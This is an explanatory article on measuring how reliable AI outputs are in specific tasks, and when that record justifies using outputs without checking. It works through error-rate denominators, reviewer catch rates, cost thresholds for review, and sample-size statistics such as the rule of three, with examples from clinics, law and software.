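# Track Records of AI Reliability by Domain, and When They Justify Relying on AI Outputs

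## What a track record of AI outputs consists of

People who use AI systems at work often have to decide whether to use an output as it stands or spend time checking it. The output might be a doctor's drafted clinic note, a lawyer's memo that cites court cases, or a programmer's proposed change to a piece of software. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) treats this as a decision about reliance and adopts the goal, taken from research on automation, that people's reliance on a system should match its actual reliability rather than be as high as possible.

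The most direct evidence of reliability is a track record, a count of how often a system's outputs proved right or wrong in real use, for a stated task, version and period. The idea predates modern AI. Aviation engineers can defend a piece of software by citing its "product service history", which the industry standard DO-178B defines as an unbroken period in which the software runs in a known environment while someone records its failures. Ferrell and Ferrell (2002), in *Software Service History Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found the concept simple in theory but very troublesome in practice, because people disagreed about how to measure past performance and whether it was relevant to the new use. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply the same approach to AI. They say a reliability claim needs a definition of failure,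 a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and holds only while those conditions stay materially the same.

### The parts of a record

Suppose a hospital clinic uses an AI system to draft letters to patients. It sends 10,000 of them, a clinician reviews 200, and 6 turn out to contain an error. All the figures are invented. A full record would look like this:

| Part | Entry for the letters |
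|---|---|
| Task | Draft a letter giving a patient's test results, treatment and next appointment |
| System, version, period | One named system, one version, January to March |
| Exposure | 10,000 letters |
| Sample | 200 letters, chosen at random |
| Reference standard | A clinician compares each letter with the patient's file |
| Errors by severity | 5 letters with a wrong appointment detail, 1 with a wrong drug dose |
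| Case mix | 180 routine letters (2 errors), 20 complicated ones (4 errors) |
| Human baseline | 8 errors in 200 letters that staff wrote themselves |

The field error rate is the number of errors found in real use divided by the number of outputs checked. Here it is 6/200, or 3%. The denominator excludes letters that nobody opened, because the clinician could not have found errors in them. The exposure, which is the amount of use in which an error could have occurred, is 10,000 letters. Multiplying the error rate by the exposure gives an estimate of about 300 faulty letters, provided the clinic chose the 200 at random. Without a denominator, "six errors" could mean a rate of 3% or 0.06%, depending on whether the reader divides by 200 or 10,000.

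An error rate depends on how exposure is counted. Researchers who study drug errors in hospitals count "opportunities for error". In *The impact of a hospital electronic prescribing and medication administration system*, an opportunity is any dose given that an observer could judge correct or incorrect, plus any dose that staff should have given but did not. AI outputs can also contain errors of omission. A letter that leaves out an abnormal test result may contain no false sentence, so a reviewer who looks only for false sentences will pass it. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation* narrows the denominator further, to the items in which a given kind of error is possible. If only 50 of the 200 letters mention a drug dose and one of those doses is wrong, the error rate is 1 in 50, or 2%. A reader who sees "1 in 200" will underrate the danger in any letter that mentions a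 dose. The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. Ferrell and Ferrell note that flight hours would greatly overstate the use of software that works only during landing. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, Pan and colleagues suggest counting task-hours or tool calls.

A reference standard is the procedure that decides whether an output was right. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) explains that medical researchers assume this procedure detects the patient's true state, so every accuracy figure for a new test depends on that assumption. In the clinic, if letters are checked against the patient's file, a letter that copies an outdated dose from the file will pass. A reviewer who reads for sense without opening the file will pass the wrong dose too, and one who notices only half the errors will report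 an error rate of 3% when the true rate is 6%.

A faulty standard can also cause correct outputs to be marked wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran language models on financial documents and at one point used an answer key that wrongly treated a client as meeting certain legal size thresholds, when its figures fell below all of them. Two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and Ahuja found the error only by looking into a result that seemed implausible.

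Some cases cannot be judged. If the clinic cannot find the patient's file for 20 of the 200 letters, it can drop them and report 6/180, or 3.3%, or count them all as failures and report 26/200, or 13%. Fierenz and colleagues set out six ways to treat such events and want researchers to choose before the study begins. Most diagnostic studies exclude patients with missing or inconclusive results, which tends to make the test look better than it is, because the excluded cases are often the hard ones. The same problem arises when an AI system declines to answer. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person, but a clinic that bought the system to save staff time might not. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which deals with public services, treats such choices as the responsibility of the organisation, which has to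 decide which properties matter and how much variation it will accept.

Severity is the harm an error does or could do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot separate a harmless formatting slip from the deletion of someone's files. They borrow a formula from safety engineering:

risk = (probability of a violation) × (average severity when one occurs)

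A violation here means a breach of a stated constraint, with a severity of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If the clinic scores its five appointment errors as low and the wrong dose as high, average severity is (5 × 0.25 + 1)/6 = 0.375. Multiplying that by the 3% error rate gives a risk of about 0.011. Six wrong doses would have given the same error rate but a risk of 0.03. One weakness of the formula is that a high-severity error scores the same as four low-severity ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason, since an average can hide a rare catastrophe. A record that lists errors by severity class avoids both problems and lets readers apply weights that suit their use.

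The case mix is the proportions of easy, hard, common and rare cases that a system handles. In the example, the system errs in about 1% of routine letters and 20% of complicated ones. Its overall error rate is 3% only because nine in ten letters are routine. In a clinic where half the letters are complicated, the same system would have an error rate of about 11%.

Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with a pregnancy test. The test would look more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either plainly pregnant or very likely not, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a family doctor who reads two studies of the same test for bacterial infection.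 One study compared hospital patients known to have an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and its figures imply that 78% of patients who test positive in the doctor's own practice are infected. The other studied the general population, and its figures imply 50%.

Relevant experience can therefore be much scarcer than total experience. Ferrell and Ferrell mention a program with 10,000 copies in use, of which 10 might run in conditions like those of the proposed use. Their most expensive example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused alignment software from Ariane 4. The software's history came from a different launch sequence, and its failure on Ariane 5 set off the events that led the rocket to self-destruct.

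The version belongs in the record for a similar reason. Suppose the supplier had replaced the system in mid-February, and the sample held 100 letters from each version, with 5 errors from the old one and 1 from the new. The pooled error rate of 3% would not be accurate for either version. Ferrell and Ferrell therefore split a product's history by version, which is tedious when only some users install an update.

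Finally, the human baseline is the error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. Staff at the clinic made errors in 4% of their own letters, so the system's 3% looks ordinary, though samples of 200 are too small to show which is better. If staff had made errors in only 0.5%, the same 3% would be alarming. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) requires people and AI systems to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. It proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least secondary education, which suits a measure of general ability. The clinic should instead use the staff who would otherwise write the letters, working at their usual pace. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, also requires testers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were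 recruited. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 benchmark reports for models that interpret images and found that 52 gave no human baseline.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about AI outputs comes from benchmarks, sampled review of real outputs, and reports of harm. Only sampled review directly measures the error rate in real use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. It is quick and repeatable, and it puts no patient at risk. The clinic could use a benchmark of 500 made-up patient files to help choose between two suppliers, but not to work out what share of its March letters was wrong, because those letters depended on that month's patients, badly kept files and hurried staff. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,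 states more generally that controlled tests before release cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

Sampled review applies the reference standard to a sample of the real outputs, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction come from the same body of work. It takes expert time and sometimes compromises privacy. A reviewer of patient letters, for example, has to open patient files. Rao and colleagues list the tension between monitoring and confidentiality among the barriers that practitioners raised.

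Reports of harm arrive when something has gone wrong and somebody notices. They can reveal a grave error that a sample of 200 would probably miss, and they show how it happened. But they don't include the total number of outputs, and they usually leave out some of the errors. A patient who gets the wrong dose in a letter may have no way of knowing it. Ferrell and Ferrell found several reasons why problems with software in general go unreported: some users never report them, others stop reporting once they find a workaround, and vendors may not ask to hear about a fault they already know. One participant in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report complained that which AI incidents become known depends heavily on news coverage. Pan and colleagues sensibly use incident narratives to classify causes, but not to compute rates. If the clinic has received two complaints about 10,000 letters,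 it knows that at least two patients were unhappy, but not that the other 9,998 letters were correct.

### How narrow the task must be

A track record doesn't work for a unit as broad as "medicine" or "coding". Drafting a note and choosing a dose are both medicine, but their records would have almost nothing in common. A colleague can check a note against a recording of the visit. The right dose depends on the patient's kidneys, weight and other drugs, and the evidence that it was wrong may be an injury. The hard cases also differ, as do the people whose performance serves as the baseline. A pooled "medical error rate" would mostly reflect the proportion of notes to doses in the sample.

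The same goes for human professionals. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that how far to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the setting is and on the expert's opportunity to learn its regularities. A person can meet those conditions in one part of a job but not another. Their example is an auditor who is skilled with accounts receivable but much weaker at detecting fraud.

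Even a single workflow can include two tasks. Ahuja asked models whether a closing balance agreed with a list of transactions and, if not, how large the difference was. A tool could do well on the first question and badly on the second, so a firm that needs the amount learns little from a record of yes-or-no answers. For the same reason, *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic tests, includes an item on the test's intended use, which readers need to know to interpret the accuracy figures.

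Each split leaves fewer cases to judge each part by. It is reasonable to stop when another split would not change the reference standard, the severity of errors or the error rate enough to alter anyone's decision. The letters are clearly worth separating into routine and complicated ones, but probably not by day of the week.

### How correctness becomes known

How fast a track record can grow depends largely on how soon someone can tell whether an output was right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides tasks into fully verifiable ones, where a check can settle the matter immediately; ideally verifiable ones, where checking becomes easy once some missing information is available; and unverifiable ones, where whether an answer is acceptable depends on who is judging it. In working life, these roughly correspond to outputs that can be tested right away, outputs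 that can be judged once the outcome is known, and outputs that can never be conclusively judged.

People can quickly check mathematical proofs and much code. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls this easy verification, because a person can confirm the result without understanding how the system reached it. The paper contrasts this with "shaky" verification. Its example is thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) notes that checking code still requires an environment to run it in, while healthcare tends to require expensive human judgement or elaborate automated grading.

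AI outputs can be scored much faster in some domains than in others. An automatic test suite might score 10,000 code changes overnight. If a treatment recommendation takes two years to show its effect, 10,000 recommendations made this month will yield no scored cases for two years. And if the supplier replaces the system every six months, the first outcomes for any version will arrive eighteen months after its retirement, however heavily it was used. Institutions usually respond by substituting a faster reference standard, such as a second physician's opinion, for the outcome they care about. The record then grows quickly, but it measures agreement with physicians, so their mistakes will carry over into it.

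The same output can contain some errors that surface quickly and others that surface slowly. A code change may pass its tests within minutes but contain a security hole that is discovered a year later, so an AI's track record on code can be long for test failures and nearly empty for security holes. A lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, but must wait months to learn whether the argument persuades a judge. If the client settles on the AI's advice, nobody will learn how the trial would have ended.

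## When an output can be used without checking

Checking takes time, and most outputs of a good system are fine without it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities: the probability p that an output contains an error, the average loss L if the error gets through, the cost c of a check, and the catch rate d, the share of errors the check finds before they do harm.

### The cost rule

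Someone who uses outputs unchecked loses pL on average. Someone who checks pays c every time and still loses L whenever an error is present and the check misses it, which happens with probability p(1 − d). The average costs per output are therefore:

unchecked use: pL

checked use: c + p(1 − d)L

Checking is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L < pL. Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves c < pdL, so a check pays when it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. Dividing by dL gives the error rate above which checking pays:

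p > c/(dL)

Suppose a check costs 5 dollars of staff time, an error costs 2,000 dollars, and the check finds 60% of errors. Checking then saves money only if the error rate is above 5/(0.6 × 2,000), or about 0.42%, which is one output in 240. If the check finds only 30% of errors, this threshold rises to about 0.83%. The outputs are no safer at the higher threshold; the check is just less effective for the same 5 dollars.

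A third option is to do the task by hand. Suppose the work costs 40 dollars and people make an error in 0.5% of cases, which brings the total to 50 dollars. The table gives the average cost per output in dollars.

| AI error rate | Unchecked | Checked, 60% caught | Checked, 30% caught | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4 | 6.60 | 7.80 | 50 |
| 1% | 20 | 13 | 19 | 50 |
| 5% | 100 | 45 | 75 | 50 |

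At a 5% error rate, the AI system is worth using only if someone checks its outputs and catches at least 55% of the errors. With a lower catch rate or no checking, using the system costs more than doing without it.

Real checks can be slow. C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* describes an analysis of 146,000 messages between patients and doctors at Dartmouth Health, in which researchers found that editing an AI-drafted reply can take longer than writing one from scratch. Checking can also make an output worse. JUCM, an urgent care journal, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians produced discharge notes for 50 cases. On a five-point scale for completeness, unedited AI drafts scored 4.34, drafts edited by the physicians scored 4.23, and manually written notes scored 4.03. The editing apparently removed some useful content,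 though the edited notes also scored higher than the manual ones for correctness.

The rule so far treats a check as a fixed procedure, but a reviewer can choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If an error that is present takes κ minutes to find on average, the catch rate after V minutes is

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Let L now be the loss in minutes, and R the minutes it takes to repair an error once someone finds it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the probability of an undetected error, p·e^(−V/κ), exceeds κ/(L − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600, this threshold is about 0.85%.

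As long as the system's error rate is above 0.85%, a well-informed reviewer lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, however good the system is. If the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves about 11.5 minutes per output, but the finished work contains as many errors as before. Quality improves only once the system is good enough to use unchecked. The exact result depends on the exponential formula, and Lijo found that the rate drifts under other assumptions about how quickly people find errors.

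### How many errors reviewers catch

Doctors who sign off on AI drafts may catch most errors of one kind but miss most of another. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department of discharge summaries, the documents that families and other doctors receive when a patient goes home. Researchers randomised 153 children to summaries assembled from a standard template or drafted by a language model, and analysed 117 of them. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%).

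Both figures are rough because each is based on only 22 errors, but the gap between them is large. A doctor who has just seen the child may find an unsupported claim odd, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can read perfectly well. The average catch rate, 55%, describes neither type of error. A reader looks for every type at once, so the fuller version of the rule is to calculate p × d × L for each type and compare the sum with c. The missed abbreviation errors may have had a small L, since the researchers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records to be seriously consequential.

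Other studies of doctors have found catch rates closer to the lower figure. Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked primary care doctors to review them. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write clinic notes, cites a vendor's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the faulty notes. But the vendor had an interest in that conclusion,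 and any false alarms by its reviewer would make the clinicians' catch rate look lower than it was.

Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human editing reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so its errors may be easier to spot than those of a fluent language model.

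Hospitals can easily measure how much doctors edit AI-drafted notes, but this is a poor substitute for measuring the share of errors they catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in 960 notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A doctor may have left a note untouched because it had no errors or because they were in a hurry. To tell which, someone has to compare the original draft and the final version with the facts.

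AI systems can do some of the checking, but they miss some errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the reviewers caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. The study did not count false alarms, each of which would add to the work of checking.

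Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in language models that check clinical notes against a transcript of the visit. They paired each flawed note with a correct version and measured how often the checker scored the flawed one lower. Guessing would give 50%. Depending on the checker's design, the figure was 79% to 94% when the note contained something false, but 50% to 63% when it left something out. This gap is serious because three published audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. Checkers did better when asked to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the correct ones. Doctors may not have the same trouble with omissions, since those in Biro and colleagues' study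 caught them about as often as other errors.

### Trust, time and blame

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on how many errors the reviewer expects to find. In Lijo's model, if the true error rate is above about 8.5%, a reviewer who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per output but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who trusts the system ten times too little loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo then tested over-trust on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting system erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

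The experiment involved no people, but a study at the New York hospital system NYU Langone is consistent with its results. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries, while the senior doctors who then reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in them. NYU Langone has since attached a link to every fact in an AI-generated summary. If the links make facts quicker to verify, they should help more than a warning to be careful, because reducing the effort of checking lowers both the number of errors that get through and the total cost in Lijo's model.

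Reviewers can also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The target counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that maintainers have accepted. By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled.

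The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load by approving roughly twice as many without comment. Reverts and follow-up fixes stayed flat, though these are coarse measures of quality.

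The cost rule assumes that an organisation can buy any number of checks at price c. When reviewers' hours are fixed, time spent checking one output is time not spent catching errors in others. Suppose a reviewer has one free hour. Reviewing one large change would take the whole hour and prevent an average loss of 300 dollars. Reviewing six small changes would take ten minutes each and prevent an average loss of 80 dollars each, or 480 dollars in total. The reviewer should check the small ones, even though checking the large one would also save more than it costs. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review; otherwise, the choice falls to whoever is busiest.

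Fear of blame also affects checking. Bettelheim (2026), in the Axios report *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, describes experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. When the same happened with a lung cancer, 78.7% did. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, for the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports 652 jurors in one case and 682 in the other.

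The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, and the patient suffered the same harm. A doctor who expects more blame for disagreeing with the AI has a reason to go along with it even when it seems wrong, and a reviewer who is afraid to disagree will catch fewer errors. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. So a published error rate may protect doctors as well as help them decide when to check.

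A second reading had a similar effect in a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. But reading every scan twice takes time, and all of these findings come from hypothetical cases.

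### Where the rule fails

The cost rule uses average losses, which can be misleading when a few errors are catastrophic. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 are harmless and the last one costs 2 million dollars. The average loss is still 2,000 dollars and the threshold still 0.42%, but a small medical practice might not survive that one error. A record containing 300 errors would have about a three in four chance of including none of the costly ones, and anyone who estimated L from a record without them would conclude that checking was a waste of money. If a mistake could kill a patient or destroy the only copy of a file, it makes more sense to set a limit on the acceptable probability of error and check until the process meets it.

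The rule also goes wrong when the person deciding whether to check doesn't bear the full loss. If a clinic would pay only 200 dollars of a 2,000-dollar loss and the patient the rest, the clinic's own threshold is 4.2%, ten times too high. The supplier of the system may have even less at stake. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that healthcare providers in most US states remain liable when something goes wrong while they are using an AI tool. The American Medical Association argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm. Blame can also lead to too much checking. A radiologist who orders an unnecessary scan to avoid contradicting the AI passes the cost and anxiety on to the patient.

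Finally, many errors can have one cause. If a batch of 10,000 letters has an error rate of 0.3%, which is below the threshold, and the errors are independent, about 30 letters will be wrong, at a total cost of 60,000 dollars. If there is instead a 0.3% chance of a faulty update that makes every letter wrong, the average loss is still 60,000 dollars, but it comes from a small chance of losing 20 million. Reading ten of the letters before sending the batch would cost 50 dollars and almost certainly reveal the fault. Occasional checks can therefore be well worth it even when checking every output is not.

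### Checking only the doubtful cases

Under selective reliance, the system handles the cases it is confident about and a person handles the rest. To test whether this works, reviewers can check a sample of outputs for errors, sort them from most to least confident, and plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate against the share of cases the system handles. The table gives an invented example for 10,000 outputs.

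| Confidence | Outputs | Errors | Error rate in group | Share handled so far | Error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| High | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 60% | 0.33% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 80% | 1% |
| Low | 2,000 | 220 | 11% | 100% | 3% |

The cut-off for leaving cases unchecked should depend on the error rate of the next cases to be added, not on the average for all unchecked cases. If the system handles 60% of cases unchecked, its average error rate is 0.33%, which is below the earlier threshold of 0.42%. But the last 1,000 of those cases have an error rate of 1%, so checking them would cost 5,000 dollars and prevent an average loss of 12,000. The cut-off here should therefore be 50%. Compared with checking everything, this cut-off halves the reviewers' work and saves 13,000 dollars after counting the extra errors.

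This depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong. If it is equally confident about its good and bad outputs, every group will have an error rate of 3%, and handing over the low-confidence cases will not lower the error rate of the rest. The curve also changes with the case mix, so a clinic with more complicated patients needs its own curve. An organisation can use fixed criteria as well as confidence, as Utah does in its rules for passing AI prescription renewals to doctors.

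Some errors will still be in cases that nobody flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to flag payments likely to be wrong in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it was capable of detecting, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when ordinary review was added. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 reached the target with flagged-case review alone and 27 with ordinary review added. Ordinary review still helped because it could find errors in unflagged cases.

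### Outputs a machine can verify

Some outputs can be checked so well that their author's track record hardly matters. A proof assistant such as Lean checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions or earlier results. In terms of the cost rule, d is very close to 1 for errors of logic and c is usually small, so the remaining loss, p(1 − d)L, is tiny even if p is large. An AI system could produce 99 faulty proofs for every correct one and still be useful, because the kernel would reject the 99. The kernel's track record matters instead, and it covers every proof that anyone has run through it.

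People still need to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting function and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof assistant will correctly accept the proof. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a theorem about all objects with certain properties is trivially true if no such object exists. Someone also has to check which axioms the proof uses, since Lean lets authors add their own, and an author could assume the difficult part.

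Reading the statement, its definitions and its axioms is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires someone who knows the subject. Ordinary software tests divide the work similarly but give a weaker guarantee, because a program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include.

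## How many checked cases show that errors are rare

The cost rule compares a system's error rate with a threshold, but nobody can observe the true rate. People see only the number of errors in the cases they check, and a flawed system can produce a sample with no errors. A system that errs in 1 letter in 1,000 has a 78% chance of producing 250 correct letters in a row, and one that errs in 1 in 100 has an 8% chance.

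### The rule of three

Suppose each output has the same probability p of containing an error, and an error in one output makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that n outputs are all correct is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) almost equals −p, so

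p ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 250 checks with no errors, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample of 250 would have had less than a 5% chance. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, which raises the bound to 1.8%.

To show that an error rate is below a target, someone has to check enough cases and find no errors. The number needed is about 3 divided by the target. The worked example for the cost rule had a threshold of 0.42%, which requires 720 cases with no errors. At 5 dollars a check, checking them costs 3,600 dollars. A target of one error in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases with no errors and costs 150,000 dollars.

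These figures assume that the checks find every error. If the checks catch only a fraction d of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after n apparently clean cases is 3/(dn). For 250 apparently clean letters, the bound is 2% if the checks catch 60% of errors, and 4.4% if they catch 27%, the catch rate for wrong abbreviations in Yesil's trial.

The rule also assumes that the evaluators chose the sample before seeing any results. If the true error rate is 1.2%, about one in twenty batches of 250 cases will contain no errors, so a supplier who checked twenty batches and published only the best would probably have an error-free batch to publish.

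### When the sample contains errors

Each error found raises the upper bound on the error rate, so meeting a target requires checking more cases. The table gives one-sided 95% bounds.

| Errors found | Upper bound after 250 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 63,000 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 105,000 |

A confidence interval gives a lower bound as well as an upper one. The invented clinic found 6 errors in 200 AI letters, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 6.4%. It found 8 errors in 200 staff letters, which gives an interval of about 1.7% to 7.7%. The intervals overlap so much that the clinic cannot tell whether the AI or the staff had the lower error rate.

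How large a sample would settle it? The usual convention is to aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true rates are p₁ and p₂. The number of cases needed on each side is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from choosing 95% confidence and 80% power. A clinic needs about 3,800 AI letters and 3,800 human ones to tell an AI error rate of 2% from a human baseline of 3%, and about 5,300 of each to tell 3% from 4%. The gap between the rates matters most, because the formula squares it. If the AI system's true rate were 1% against the same 3% baseline, the clinic would need only about 770 of each.

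A long record of human errors reduces the number of letters the clinic has to check. If it knows from years of data that its staff err in 3% of letters, it needs only about 2,000 AI letters, and no new human ones, to detect a lower AI error rate of 2%.

### Clustered cases

Errors often come in groups. A doctor's unusual way of dictating might lead to errors in many of that doctor's letters, and a bad template could cause an error in every letter that uses it. Checking 25 letters from one doctor therefore reveals less about the overall error rate than checking one letter from each of 25 doctors.

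Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the cases in a cluster are. It runs from 0, when they are no more alike than any others, to 1, when they all succeed or fail together. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect. Suppose the clinic's 250 letters come from 10 doctors, 25 each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 74. With no errors found, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.2% to about 4.1%. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, the clinic would need 102,000 letters instead of 30,000.

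The clinic can't estimate ρ from a sample with no errors, because it would need to see whether errors cluster. It has to either use a value from similar work or spread its sample over as many doctors, templates and weeks as it can.

### Failures too rare to test for

If a failure could kill people, even one in 10,000 may be far too many. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. A tester running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one fail.

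The two NASA researchers also considered whether a tester could take a shortcut by extrapolating the decline in failures as programmers find and fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

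Systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run each in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3. Many AI tasks are like this. For example, a clinic might write a few hundred letters a day, while a computer can generate thousands an hour. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. When a clinician has to compare each letter with a file, this checking takes most of the time.

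Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar case in 1993 using Bayesian statistics, which combines new evidence with a prior belief. If someone starts out thinking every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely and then sees n correct outputs in a row, the chance that the next n are all correct is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). After a thousand correct outputs, that chance is only about 50%, so a thousand correct outputs are weak grounds for expecting no errors in the next thousand. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

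Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible because an organisation can use testing to check that an error rate is below 1%, but has to rely mostly on other methods if it needs a rate below one in a billion.

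### What other evidence can add

People usually know something about a system before they check it. They may know how similar systems performed, or how an earlier version did, though they should discount that record if the system has changed. In the simplest Bayesian model, such evidence counts as extra cases without errors. If it counts as 1,000 cases, then 250 new checks without an error lower the upper bound on the error rate to 3/1,250, or 0.24%.

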